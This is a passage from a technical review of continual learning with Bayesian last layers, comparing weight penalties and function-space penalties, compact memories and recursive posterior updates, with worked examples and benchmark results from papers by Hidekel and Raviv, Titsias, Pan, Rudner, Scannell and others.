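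| Equal in all directions, λ = 1 | (0.733, 0.667) | −0.067 | 0 |
| None, smallest change that fits the new point | (0.700, 0.700) | −0.100 | 0 |

A continual learner should be judged against the batch solution, which may differ from the old predictions. The exact update changes old predictions because the new outcome carries information about the whole line. Hidekel and Raviv call any change in old predictions forgetting, which would include these changes. The diagonal penalty changes the prediction at x = 0 by less than the exact update does, and is further from the batch solution as a result.

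With more old data, the equal penalty does much worse. Suppose the old data contained each of the two points 100 times, and the new outcome at x = −1 were 3. The exact update would move the prediction at x = 0 by 0.06, whereas the equal penalty with λ = 1 would move it by 1.0. A larger λ would prevent this, but it would also restrict changes in directions that the old data did not determine.

### Experiments on forgetting

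Hidekel and Raviv first checked the direction of the predicted change. They split the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into ten tasks, trained a shared output layer on frozen features with squared error, and measured the cosine similarity between predicted and actual changes. It was 0.994 with a ResNet-18 and within 0.00001 of 1 with two larger pretrained networks, ViT-B/16 and DINOv2. They attribute the ResNet-18's lower similarity to training that had not fully converged. Cosine similarity does not measure the size of the change, but the derivation shows that the predicted size is also correct for a linear output layer trained to convergence.

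When the whole network was trained, the formula used derivatives of the output in place of features and was only an approximation. The similarity was still above 0.99 for small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The size of K_AB also predicted which pairs of tasks would interfere most, though much less well on CIFAR-10 (rank correlation 0.36) than on MNIST (0.88).

They then compared several ways to prevent forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes in each weight separately, in proportion to an estimate of how much predictions on the old data depend on it. Learning without forgetting (LwF) penalises changes in the outputs at stored inputs. Their own spectral method penalises output changes only along the leading eigenvectors of K_AA, the directions in which old predictions can change most easily. The table gives the final accuracy over all classes with a shared output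 layer.

| Method | CIFAR-100, frozen features | MNIST, whole network trained | CIFAR-10, whole network trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 9.9% | 19.8% | 18.7% |
| LwF | 39.8% | 80.3% | 29.0% |
| Spectral | 39.9% | 77.9% | 32.0% |

A network that could classify only the last task's classes would score at most about 10% on CIFAR-100 and 20% on the other two data sets, which had five tasks of two classes each. EWC did no better than that. On MNIST, its network put 98.7% of old digits into new classes, but it classified 84.4% of them correctly when Hidekel and Raviv restricted its outputs to the old classes. With a separate output layer for each task, EWC's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 88.4%, close to LwF's 89.2%.

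With frozen features, a squared penalty on function values is also a penalty on weights with the matrix ΦᵀΦ, as it was for the repelling output heads. Hidekel and Raviv's conclusion that protecting old outputs requires a penalty on functions, and that a better-weighted penalty on the weights would not be enough, therefore doesn't follow in this case. EWC omits the off-diagonal entries of this matrix, which describe how the old data constrain combinations of weights. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, so the full matrix takes up about a megabyte. In regression on 0/1 class labels with equal noise variances, one matrix serves all 100 classes, and the exact recursion would match batch training. Hidekel and Raviv did not test this recursion. They tested one non-diagonal method, gradient projection memory, which scored about 10% on the frozen features. It blocks weight changes along the main directions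 of the old gradients and doesn't use the full matrix as a penalty.

They found that forgetting is concentrated in a few directions, which is useful when few old inputs can be stored. In the whole network trained on MNIST, one direction out of 500 accounted for 78% of the squared change in old outputs. When they replaced the errors on the new task with random numbers of the same total size, the leading direction's share fell to 1%, so the concentration depends on the new task as well as the network. The spectral method was more accurate than LwF with 20 stored inputs (71.8% against 67.1%), but less accurate with 200 (88.3% against 92.4%).

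### Why classification makes the recursion approximate

In classification, the old posterior can still serve as the new prior, but it is no longer Gaussian, so a mean and covariance can't describe it completely. The precision that a data point adds doesn't depend on the weights in regression, but in two-class classification it is p(1 − p)φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ, where the predicted probability p changes with the weights. A stored Gaussian keeps this curvature at its value when the task ended, even if later tasks change the weights.

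The error can be large for a confident classifier. Suppose there is one feature, equal to 1, one training example from the positive class, and a prior variance of 222. The trained weight is then 4, where p = 0.982 and the example's curvature is only 0.018. If a later task pulls the weight down to 0, the old example's true loss plus the prior term has a slope of −0.5 there, which pushes the weight back up. The Laplace approximation stored at 4 has a slope of only −0.089 at 0, so its push is less than a fifth as strong.

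Variational inference reduces this problem by averaging the curvature over the posterior instead of taking it at one point. The recursive method that Duran-Martin uses for logistic regression fits a new Gaussian after each data point:

μ_t = μ_{t−1} + Σ_{t−1} E[∇ log p(y_t | w)]

Σ_t⁻¹ = Σ_{t−1}⁻¹ − E[∇² log p(y_t | w)]

The averages are over the new Gaussian, which appears on both sides of the update equation, so the program must repeat the update a few times for each data point. For a linear model with Gaussian noise, the method reduces to the exact recursion. In a small classification experiment, the weights gradually approached those of batch logistic regression. Each step replaces the true posterior with a Gaussian, so errors can accumulate, and the result can depend on the order of the data.

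### Penalising weights and function values together

Khan and Swaroop proposed a different summary of the old data in *Knowledge-Adaptation Priors* (2021). It combines a penalty on function values with a penalty on weights:

𝒦(w) = D_f(f(w)‖f(w_A)) + τD_w(w‖w_A)

D_f measures the change in predictions at a set of stored inputs, D_w measures the change in the weights, and τ sets the balance between them. The gradient of 𝒦 is meant to equal the gradient of the loss on all the old data, which would make minimizing the new-data loss plus 𝒦 equivalent to training on the old and new data together.

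For regression with noise variance 1 and prior precision 1/σ_w², the two parts are

𝒦(w) = ½‖Φ_A(w − w_A)‖² + ‖w − w_A‖²/(2σ_w²)

If the memory contains every old input, this equals ½(w − w_A)ᵀA(w − w_A), which is the negative log of the old posterior density, up to a constant. The function part accounts for the old data and the weight part for the original prior. In the example with a third data point, using both parts gives the exact weights, (0.750, 0.667). The weight penalty alone gives (0.733, 0.667), and the function penalty alone gives (0.733, 0.700).

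In logistic regression, the function penalty compares the old and new predicted probabilities, so its curvature changes with w, as the true loss's does. In the example with one training point, the slope at w = 0 is −0.482 for the function penalty and −0.018 for the weight penalty. Their sum, −0.5, is exactly the slope of the true loss, whereas the Laplace approximation gave −0.089. The memory needs no labels, because the gradients from the label errors and the prior cancel at the trained weights. The match is exact only if the memory contains every old input and w_A is the batch solution for the old data.

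### A compact memory

To avoid storing every old input, the memory can use vectors that aren't the features of real inputs. In linear regression, the eigenvectors of ΦᵀΦ, weighted by their eigenvalues, give the same penalty as all the old inputs. At most D of them have nonzero eigenvalues, so the memory never needs more than D vectors, however much data arrives. At that size, it holds the same information as the D × D matrix ΦᵀΦ.

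For binary logistic regression, Khan and Swaroop showed that the same number of vectors can reproduce the gradient exactly. The catch is that the weight on each vector depends on the current w, and computing it requires all the old data. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Compact Memory for Continual Logistic Regression*, keep the vectors' weights fixed and match the curvature of the loss at one point only. After each task, their method has two steps:

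1. Train the output weights on the new data plus the penalty from the current memory.
2. At the trained weights, add the curvature from the new data to that of the old memory, and find the set of weighted vectors that best reproduces the total.

The second step uses probabilistic principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of a matrix by repeated small updates. With several classes, the method sums the curvature over classes and ignores interactions between them, so all classes share one set of vectors.

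Jung and colleagues tested the method on Split-ImageNet, which divides ImageNet's 1,000 classes into ten tasks. They took the features from a frozen image network trained with CLIP, a method for learning from images and their captions.

| Method | Memory, as a share of the data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of old examples | 0.3% | 30% |
| Compact memory | 0.3% | 60% |
| Compact memory | 2% | 74% |
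| Batch training | All data | 77.6% |

Because the features were frozen, the whole difference comes from what each method retains about the old data. The compact memory also outperformed a knowledge-adaptation prior with randomly chosen inputs, which suggests that choosing the vectors well matters as much as the form of the penalty.

The comparison lacks a simple baseline, the exact recursion for regression on 0/1 class labels. The CLIP network, a ViT-L/14, normally produces 768 features, so this recursion would need a matrix the size of only 768 vectors, plus one sum per class. By comparison, 0.3% of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images is about 3,800 vectors. The recursion would match its own batch solution exactly, though that solution might be less accurate than batch logistic regression. Anyone building a system with frozen features should try it first.

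The compact memory can also provide error bars, since its curvature at the trained weights approximates the precision matrix of a Laplace approximation. The results above measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether those error bars would be reliable.

### Recursive updates in Bayesian optimisation

Recursive updates suit Bayesian optimisation because each trial adds one data point, and choosing the next trial requires an updated posterior. *Bayesian Optimization via Continual Variational Last Layer Training* (Brunzema, Jordahn and colleagues, 2024) uses the variational last layer that Harrison and colleagues developed. With fixed features, the optimum of the variational objective is the exact posterior, so the method can alternate between training the whole network and updating only the output weights without changing the objective. Between full training runs, it keeps a triangular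 factor of the precision matrix and updates it in O(D²) time per trial.

The program needs a test for when the features are no longer good enough. Brunzema and colleagues retrain the network whenever the model's log density for a new outcome falls below a threshold, which they set to 0. They rescale outcomes to have variance 1, and a Gaussian prediction can reach a log density of 0 only if its standard deviation is below 0.4. While the model is uncertain, the network is therefore retrained after every trial, however accurate the prediction was. Recursive updates replace retraining once the model becomes confident. The right threshold also depends on the units of the outcomes.

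This rule gave better results than retraining every five trials. It needed far less computation than retraining after every trial, but did slightly worse on standard test functions. On a 200-dimensional problem, however, the search stalled when the program chose trials by expected improvement, which favours inputs likely to beat the best result so far. Retraining more often early on nearly closed the gap. The search did not stall with Thompson sampling, and Brunzema and colleagues suggest that the extra exploration made up for the poorer features.

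Xiang, Xu and Lu (2025) apply the same idea to a language model in *Fine-tuning LLMs with variational Bayesian last layer for high-dimensional Bayesian optimization*. They use GPT-2 to turn a text description of each candidate, such as a molecule, into features. They fine-tune it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small correction to each large weight matrix, and put a variational last layer on top. Between fine-tunings, the posterior over the output weights follows the exact recursion. If the candidates come from a fixed list, the program can compute their features once and reuse them until the next fine-tuning, so it can update the posterior without running the language model.

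On a task that searches for molecules with low redox potential, Xiang and colleagues compared three schedules for updating the model. Fine-tuning after every trial worked well but took the most computation. Recursive updates alone took the least and reached comparable results a few trials later. The third schedule, which fine-tuned only after a poor prediction, fell between the two. A version with a randomly initialised language model did badly, so the recursion relies on features that are already useful. The full method, which combines models with different LoRA ranks, used 3.5 gigabytes of memory, compared with 8.4 for a last-layer Laplace approximation and 16.8 for a method that samples the LoRA weights.

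### When the features are retrained

Retraining the network rules out an exact recursive update, because the stored matrix ΦᵀΦ was computed from the old features and does not determine the new network's features for the old inputs. Brunzema and colleagues therefore reinitialise the network and the posterior and train both on all the data collected so far. Xiang and colleagues do the same with the LoRA weights, and reset the posterior over the output weights to the prior. Both methods save computation but still require storing the old data.

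Brunzema and colleagues also tried starting each retraining with the previous hidden weights and the latest posterior. This made training faster, but they found the overall benefit fairly small, and fresh random starts often helped exploration. The old posterior only gives the optimiser a starting point here, and the KL penalty still uses the original prior. Using the old posterior as the prior while training on all the data again would count the old data twice. In the three-point example, this would reduce the variance of f(0) from 0.25 to 0.14 without any new data.

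If the program can't store all the data, it can retrain on a buffer of recent observations. *Scalable Generalized Bayesian Online Neural Network Training for Sequential Decision Making* (2025) compares the two options on a video recommendation task in which users' behaviour changes over time. The variational last layer earned a higher average reward with access to stored data than with a buffer, but it ran more slowly. A method that updates both the hidden and output weights after every observation, without a buffer, earned the highest reward. It keeps a full covariance matrix for the output weights and a low-rank one for the hidden weights. On Bayesian optimisation problems, where the function stays the same, the variational last layer with stored data found better solutions than this method but took longer.

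## Learning further tasks while the features change

Training a network's hidden layers on a new task changes the features φ(x) of every input, including inputs from earlier tasks. If all the old data is still available, the network can be retrained on everything, as the Bayesian optimisation programs in the previous section do. Otherwise, the program must rely on what it stored about each old task, and a stored posterior over the output weights goes out of date because it was computed for the old features.

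### Why stored weights go out of date

In the two-point example, the features are (1, x) and the posterior mean weights are (0.8, 0.6), which predict 2.0 at x = 2. If training on another task doubles the second feature to 2x, the stored weights predict 0.8 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2 at the same point. The variance of f(2) is also wrong, because the stored covariance now gives 8.4 instead of 2.0.

Suppose the program had instead stored function values at inputs 0 and 1, with posterior means 0.8 and 1.4. With the new features, the weights that reproduce these values are 0.8 and (1.4 − 0.8)/2 = 0.3, and the prediction at x = 2 is 0.8 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.0, as before. Converting the stored covariance in the same way also restores the variance of 2.0.

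The repair works because the last layer can still express the same functions after one of its features has doubled. If the second feature becomes x² instead, the layer can no longer express all of those functions. Its predictions still match the stored values at x = 0 and x = 1, where x and x² are equal, but its prediction at x = 2 rises to 3.2. The table also includes a third change, in which the second feature levels off at 1, as a saturating unit might.

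| New second feature | f(2) from stored weights | f(2) from stored function values |
|---|---|---|
| x (no change) | mean 2.0, variance 2.0 | mean 2.0, variance 2.0 |
| 2x | mean 3.2, variance 8.4 | mean 2.0, variance 2.0 |
| x² | mean 3.2, variance 8.4 | mean 3.2, variance 8.4 |
| min(x, 1) | mean 1.4, variance 0.6 | mean 1.4, variance 0.6 |

A summary made of function values therefore preserves the function only where the summary's points determine it. The last row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on the error bars, because the variance at x = 2 falls from 2.0 to 0.6 even though no new data about the old task has arrived.

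A third stored value, at x = 2, would reveal both harmful changes, because neither new set of features can produce the values 0.8, 1.4 and 2.0 at the three inputs. This third value would be redundant if the features were frozen, but when features change, it can be worth storing more points than there are features.

### Penalising changes in the weights

An older approach tries to limit the drift by holding the whole network near its old weights. If w includes every weight in the network, the penalty that elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds to the new task's loss is

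½(w − w_old)ᵀF(w − w_old)

The matrix F estimates the curvature of the old loss and is usually diagonal. Variational continual learning (VCL) keeps a Gaussian distribution over all the weights, usually a mean-field one, and uses the old distribution as the prior for the next task. It minimises

KL(q_new‖q_old) − E[log p(y_new | w)]

where the average is over q_new. If the variances stay fixed, the KL term is also a quadratic penalty on the change in the mean weights.

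Pan, Swaroop and colleagues (2020) object in *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* that many weight settings give the same function. The two-point example shows why this is a problem for a penalty on changes in the weights. Let the second feature be vx, where v is a hidden weight equal to 1, so that the slope is 0.6v. Doubling v and halving the output weight to 0.3 leaves the function unchanged, while raising the output weight to 0.9 with v fixed makes the line 50% steeper. Both changes move the output weight by 0.3, so a penalty on the size of that move treats them the same.

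| Penalty | Double v, halve the output weight | Raise the output weight to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| EWC, diagonal F | 0.225 | 0.045 |
| EWC, full F | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Half the squared change in old predictions | 0 | 0.045 |

The diagonal penalty is five times as large for the harmless change as for the harmful one. The full-matrix penalty does better but still doesn't distinguish the two. It would equal the penalty on predictions if the features were frozen, but when the hidden weights also move, the two penalties agree only for small changes.

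### Would a more accurate posterior help?

VCL may forget because its mean-field Gaussian is a crude approximation, not because it does inference over weights. Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023), in *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*, tested this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that converges to the exact posterior if run long enough. The data were points in a plane, divided into five two-class tasks, and the network had ten hidden units and a single shared output.

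After each task, a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the sampled weights became the prior for the next task. Sampling gave 100% accuracy when the network learned all five tasks at once, so the network was capable of solving them. When it learned them in sequence, it forgot the earlier ones. VCL with a separate output layer for each task did clearly better than the sampler, despite its cruder posterior.

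The exact posterior would have given the same result as training on all the data together, so the error must come from the approximation that the program passed on. Kessler and colleagues attribute it to the mixture, which gives too little probability to weights needed for the next task. Yet draws from the mixture predicted the current task as well as the original samples did. Good predictions on the task just finished therefore can't validate a stored posterior, because later tasks may depend on its accuracy for weights that currently have low probability.

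A last layer on frozen features with Gaussian noise avoids this problem, but it can still forget earlier tasks if no single set of weights fits them all. Kessler and colleagues show this by estimating a single mean across two tasks, the first with outcomes centred on −1 and the second with outcomes centred on 1. With 110 outcomes from each task, the exact estimate ends near 0. With 20 from the first and 200 from the second, it ends near 0.82, so a large new task can dominate a small old one even when the inference is exact.

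### Storing each task as function values

Titsias and colleagues give each task its own output weights but store its function values. Write u_i for the function values at the inputs stored from task i. For a new task k, the program does the following:

1. It creates new output weights w_k and fits a Gaussian q(w_k) with a full covariance matrix. The same training run adjusts the hidden layers. The program maximises

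   Σ E_q[log p(y | w_kᵀφ(x))] − KL(q(w_k)‖p(w_k)) − Σ_{i<k} KL(q(u_i)‖p(u_i))

2. It chooses M of the task's training inputs, Z_k.
3. It converts q(w_k) into a Gaussian q(u_k) over the function values at Z_k.
4. It keeps Z_k and q(u_k), and discards the rest of the task's data.

The first two terms of the objective are the usual variational objective for the current task, and the last sum protects the old tasks. An ideal objective would also include how well the model fits all the old data. Titsias and colleagues approximate that fit using only the stored inputs, where q(u_i) is fixed, so the fit becomes a constant and drops out. As a result, the objective does not directly protect the function at old inputs that were not stored.

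The only remaining term for an old task is the KL divergence between a fixed distribution, q(u_i), and a prior that changes with the features. The prior covariance, σ_w²Φ_ZΦ_Zᵀ, uses the current features of the stored inputs. In the two-point example with both inputs stored, the divergence starts at 0.80. It rises to 1.14 if the second feature doubles, and to 46 if that feature shrinks to a tenth of its size. After such shrinkage, the two inputs have nearly equal features, so the prior strongly favors nearly equal function values, but the stored means are 0.8 and 1.4. The penalty therefore helps preserve the features that the old task needs. But if the feature x becomes x², the divergence remains 0.80 because the feature values at the stored inputs are unchanged.

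To predict for an old task, the program computes output weights from the stored values and the current features. When there are fewer stored points than features, it uses the smallest weights that reproduce the stored means. If it had kept only the value 1.4 at x = 1, then with features (1, x) it would predict 0.7 at x = 0. If the second feature then doubled, it would still predict 1.4 at x = 1, but its prediction at x = 0 would fall to 0.28.

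Pan and colleagues criticise this method because its penalty doesn't keep the new mean predictions close to the old ones. The penalty doesn't have to do this at the stored inputs, because the program recomputes the output weights to match the stored means. However, an exact match is guaranteed only if the stored inputs have linearly independent features. On one of the benchmarks below, the network had 100 units in its last hidden layer and the program kept 200 inputs per task, so after the features change there may be no output weights that reproduce all 200 stored means.

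### Choosing the inputs to keep

The simplest choice is a random subset of the training inputs. Titsias and colleagues also tried minimising

tr(K_X − K_XZ K_Z⁻¹ K_ZX)

where K_X and K_Z are the kernel matrices on the training inputs and the stored inputs, and K_XZ holds the covariances between the two sets. Each diagonal entry is the prior variance that would remain at one training input if the function values at Z were known exactly. The trace adds these up.

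If the program can keep only one input in the two-point example, keeping x = 0 leaves a variance of 2 − 1²/1 = 1 at x = 1. Keeping x = 1 leaves 1 − 1²/2 = 0.5 at x = 0, so x = 1 is the better choice under this criterion. The search starts with a random set and proposes swapping stored inputs for others. Although the criterion uses no labels, the search consistently chose one image of each digit when it stored ten images of handwritten digits.

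The criterion uses the features from the end of the task. Once the stored inputs span all the directions in which those features vary, it equals zero and can't be used to choose further points that would guard against later changes in the features.

### Noticing that the task has changed

The method described above assumes that the program is told when each new task starts. Titsias and colleagues also propose a way to detect the change. For each input x in a new batch, the program measures how far the posterior of f(x) is from its prior by averaging the KL divergences in the two directions. A low value means that the model has learned little about that input from the data so far. If a t-test shows that the values are significantly lower than those for the previous batch, the program starts a new task.

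They justify the test by saying that a Gaussian process returns to its prior far from the data, but a last layer's kernel doesn't guarantee this. In the two-point example, the score is 1.47 at the training input x = 1 and 0.05 at x = −2, but it rises back to 0.41 at x = 10. The score depends on whether the new features point in a direction that the data left undetermined, and distance alone doesn't ensure that.

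With the same test threshold of 5, the method found every task change on Split-MNIST without a false alarm. On Permuted-MNIST, it found 94% of the changes, and 95% of its alarms were correct. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, the figures were 75% and 71%. Titsias and colleagues think the smaller batches may explain these lower figures. The test can't work when tasks change gradually, or when the inputs stay the same and only the labels change.

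### The original results

Split-MNIST has five tasks, each with two of the ten digits. Each Permuted-MNIST task contains all ten digits, with the pixels shuffled in a fixed way specific to that task. Omniglot has one task per alphabet. The table gives final accuracy averaged over the tasks. The small and large memories hold 2 and 40 images per task on Split-MNIST, 10 and 200 per task on Permuted-MNIST, and 1 and 2 per character on Omniglot.

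| Method | Permuted-MNIST | Split-MNIST | Omniglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, no stored data | 84% | 63.1% | 67.3% |
| VCL, no stored data | 90% | 97.0% | – |
| VCL, large memory | 93% | 98.4% | – |
| Replay, small memory | 48.6% | – | 42.7% |
| Function values, small memory, random inputs | 48.2% | 59.8% | 69.7% |
| Function values, small memory, chosen inputs | 61.7% | 82.0% | 72.0% |
| Replay, large memory | 82.3% | 95.8% | 57.2% |
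| Function values, large memory, random inputs | 94.2% | 97.1% | 80.3% |
| Function values, large memory, chosen inputs | 94.3% | 97.8% | 81.5% |

Replay keeps some labelled examples and continues training on them, weighting each to make up for the discarded ones. On Permuted-MNIST with ten random images per task, storing function values was no better than replay. The gain at that size came from choosing the images well, but the table doesn't include replay with well-chosen images. With 200 images per task, the choice of images hardly mattered, and storing function values improved on replay by about 12 percentage points.

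These 2019 results come from small networks and are less decisive than they look. When Titsias and colleagues used a fully connected network for both their method and VCL on Omniglot, with two images per character, theirs scored 52.1% and VCL 50.5%. The large lead over EWC in the table came from a convolutional network, for which they had no reliable version of VCL. Rudner, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning via Sequential Function-Space Variational Inference*, report that they couldn't reproduce the 81.5% with the original code. They also point out that Titsias et al.'s method needs to know which task an image belongs to, even on Permuted-MNIST, where competing methods usually share one output layer across tasks and don't need that information.

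### What later methods store and penalise

Three later methods extend the idea from the last layer to all the weights by linearising the network. They keep the output weights instead of recomputing them for each old task, so they need an explicit penalty on changes in the old predictions.

| Method | What it keeps besides the inputs | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Titsias and colleagues | Mean and covariance of the function values | KL divergence from the stored values to the prior under the new features |
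| Pan and colleagues | The last network and one variance per weight | Squared change in outputs, weighted by the inverse of their old covariance |
| Rudner and colleagues | A mean and variance for every weight | KL divergence between new and old function values |
| Sparse function-space representation | Old outputs and a matrix for each class | Squared change in outputs, weighted by the curvature of all the old data |

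**Functional regularisation of memorable past.** Pan and colleagues add this penalty for each old task:

½τ Δᵀ S⁻¹ Δ

Here Δ is the change in the outputs at the stored inputs, S is the covariance of those outputs under the old posterior, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The off-diagonal entries of S encode which joint changes are plausible given the old data. With the exact posterior of the two-point example and τ = 1, the penalty is 0.135 for raising both f(0) and f(1) by 0.3. It is 0.315 for raising one and lowering the other by 0.3, because the two values are positively correlated under the posterior.

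The method keeps the examples with the largest curvature (p(1 − p) in two-class problems), which are closest to the decision boundary. On Split CIFAR, which consists of CIFAR-10 followed by five groups of ten classes from CIFAR-100, this choice raised accuracy from 45% to 70% with ten stored images per task. The covariance S helps less consistently. On Permuted-MNIST, replacing S with the identity matrix lowered accuracy from 94.6% to 87.9% with randomly chosen inputs, but by only 0.3 points with inputs chosen by curvature. On Split CIFAR, the replacement made no significant difference.

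**Sequential function-space variational inference.** The method above takes its variances from a Laplace approximation and penalises only the change in the mean. Rudner and colleagues learn the variances, and use the previous posterior as the prior in a functional variational objective. In the version they ran, each stored input contributes

½[log(v_old/v_new) + v_new/v_old − 1 + (f_new − f_old)²/v_old]

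where f and v are the mean and variance of the function value. A network that grows more certain about an old input now pays for it. Halving the variance costs 0.10 nats even if the mean stays the same. This is the sort of protection that the min(x, 1) example called for, though only at the stored inputs. To save computation, the formula ignores correlations between inputs, so in the two-point example it charges 0.19 for both of the changes that cost 0.135 and 0.315 above.

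On Split CIFAR with 200 images per task, Rudner and colleagues' method reached 77.6% accuracy, compared with 76.2% for Pan and colleagues' method, 71.6% for EWC and 67.4% for VCL. On Omniglot, it reached 83.3% with two images per character.

**Sparse function-space representation.** All the methods so far record how the network behaves at the stored inputs and lose the rest of the old data. Scannell, Mereu and colleagues (2024), in *Function-space Parameterization of Neural Networks for Sequential Learning*, fold every old data point into the penalty before discarding it. The weighting matrix is

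Σ βᵢaᵢaᵢᵀ, where aᵢ = K_Z⁻¹kᵢ

The sum runs over all the task's data. βᵢ is the curvature of the loss at data point i, and kᵢ contains the prior covariances between the function value at that point and those at the stored inputs. The vector aᵢ is used to predict the change in function value at data point i from the changes at the stored inputs, so the penalty estimates the increase in loss across the whole data set.

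Suppose the program keeps only x = 1 from the two-point example. The stored input contributes 1 to the penalty's weight. The kernel predicts that half of any change there also occurs at x = 0, which adds (½)² = 0.25, so the total weight is 1.25. If the old data contained each point 100 times, the weight would be 125, while a plain squared penalty on the one stored output would still have a weight of 1.

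The same sums let the program incorporate new data without retraining. On a small regression data set, this update took 0.04 seconds, while retraining took 18. Such updates improved predictions on three regression data sets but not on images. Scannell and colleagues suggest that the network's kernel is unreliable away from its training data, and note that the linearised model becomes outdated as new data come in.

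### Separate output layers make the benchmarks easier

Some tests of continual learning specify which task each test input belongs to, and others don't. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (Adel, 2025) gives the example of a model that first learns to tell the digit 1 from 2, and later 7 from 8. The model has to tell a 1 from a 7 only if the task isn't specified, and it must then do so without ever having trained on both together.

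Rudner and colleagues tested their method on Split-MNIST with a separate output layer for each task and with a single shared one, and the results show how much of the problem the separate layers remove.

| Inputs used for the penalty | Split-MNIST, separate outputs | Split-MNIST, shared output | Permuted-MNIST, shared output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the current task only | 99.6% | 20.2% | 84.1% |
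| One stored image per class | – | 51.4% | 89.6% |
| The usual memory | 99.5% | 92.9% | 95.8% |

The method needs no memory of the old tasks when each task has its own outputs. If the tasks share an output and the method keeps no memory, it scores the same as a network that can classify only the last two digits. Split-MNIST results with separate outputs, including those in the earlier table, are therefore weak evidence of how well a stored summary works.

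With a shared output, methods that penalise function values score much higher than those that penalise weights. Scannell and colleagues report 20.0% for EWC on Split-MNIST, and Hidekel and Raviv found the same kind of gap in their 2026 comparison when they trained the whole network. The ranking of the function-space methods is much less certain, because different groups report very different scores for the same method.

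| Split-MNIST, shared output | Rudner and colleagues | Kessler and colleagues, 200 per task | Scannell and colleagues, 40 per task | Scannell and colleagues, 200 per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCL with stored examples | 32.1% | 53.0% | 22.3% | 32.1% |
| Memorable past | 35.3% | 84.4% | 75.2% | 89.5% |
| Sequential function-space inference | 92.9% | 92.9% | 84.5% | 92.9% |
| Sparse function-space representation | – | – | 89.2% | 94.2% |

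The method of Pan and colleagues scores from 35% to 90%, depending on who ran it. Memory size may explain part of the spread, since the main text of Rudner and colleagues' paper gives 40 images per task for this comparison and the appendix gives 200. But the method reached 75% with only 40 images in the experiments of Scannell and colleagues. A lead of one or two points over a competing method is weak evidence when that method's score varies this much.

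Comparisons within one paper are safer. When Scannell and colleagues replaced their weighting matrix with the identity, they lost 1.7 points with 40 images per task and 0.5 points with 200. So most of the benefit comes from penalising changes in the outputs, and the weighting adds a little when memory is limited. On Split Fashion-MNIST, a simpler method called dark experience replay, which penalises the plain squared change in outputs, matched their method at 82.0%, so it makes sense to try the plain squared penalty first.

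Accuracy is much lower on harder images. On CIFAR-10, split into five tasks with a shared output, Kessler and colleagues report 48.9% for memorable past, 50.9% for sequential function-space inference, and 55.8% for their own method. Their method trains the hidden layers on the new data and 200 stored examples per task, describes each class by a Gaussian in feature space, and updates the Gaussians with exact formulas. Training it took 384 seconds, compared with 1,425 for memorable past and more than 12 hours for sequential function-space inference.

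These scores are all accuracies, so they don't show whether the error bars for an old task remain correct after the features change. To check this, a builder can keep some of each task's inputs out of the penalty, record the variance of f(x) at those inputs when the task ends, and measure it again after later training. If the variance falls without new data on the old task, the features may no longer separate those inputs from the stored ones.

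### Growing memory and private data

Every method in this comparison stores something for each task, so its memory use grows with the number of tasks. Computation grows too. Pan and colleagues' method computes derivatives at all the stored inputs in every training step. Titsias and colleagues suggest reducing the computation by using a random sample of the old tasks or stored inputs at each step. They leave compressing all the old tasks into one fixed-size summary to future work.

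A method can also use more memory than its number of stored images suggests. For 200 digit images of 784 pixels and ten classes, the method of Scannell and colleagues keeps ten 200 × 200 matrices, or 400,000 numbers, while the images contain 157,000. A replay method could keep several times as many images in the same space. Omniglot has only 20 drawings of each character, so storing two per character keeps a tenth of the data.

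Privacy is a more basic objection, because the stored inputs are usually real training examples. Adel treats old data as unavailable by definition, for reasons of privacy, security and computation. This would rule out the standard form of all four methods. Selecting the examples closest to the decision boundary may increase the privacy risk. In a medical data set, for example, it could keep the records of the least typical patients, who may be the easiest to identify.

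Inducing points can lie anywhere in the input space, so they don't have to be real inputs. Rudner and colleagues got high accuracy with random noise images in some of their tests with separate output layers. With a shared output layer, they got 20.2% on Split-MNIST using images from the current task, so these are no substitute for stored images. Someone who needs a shared output layer but can't keep old inputs therefore has a strong reason to freeze the hidden layers, because the exact regression update can then be done from stored sums, without keeping individual examples.
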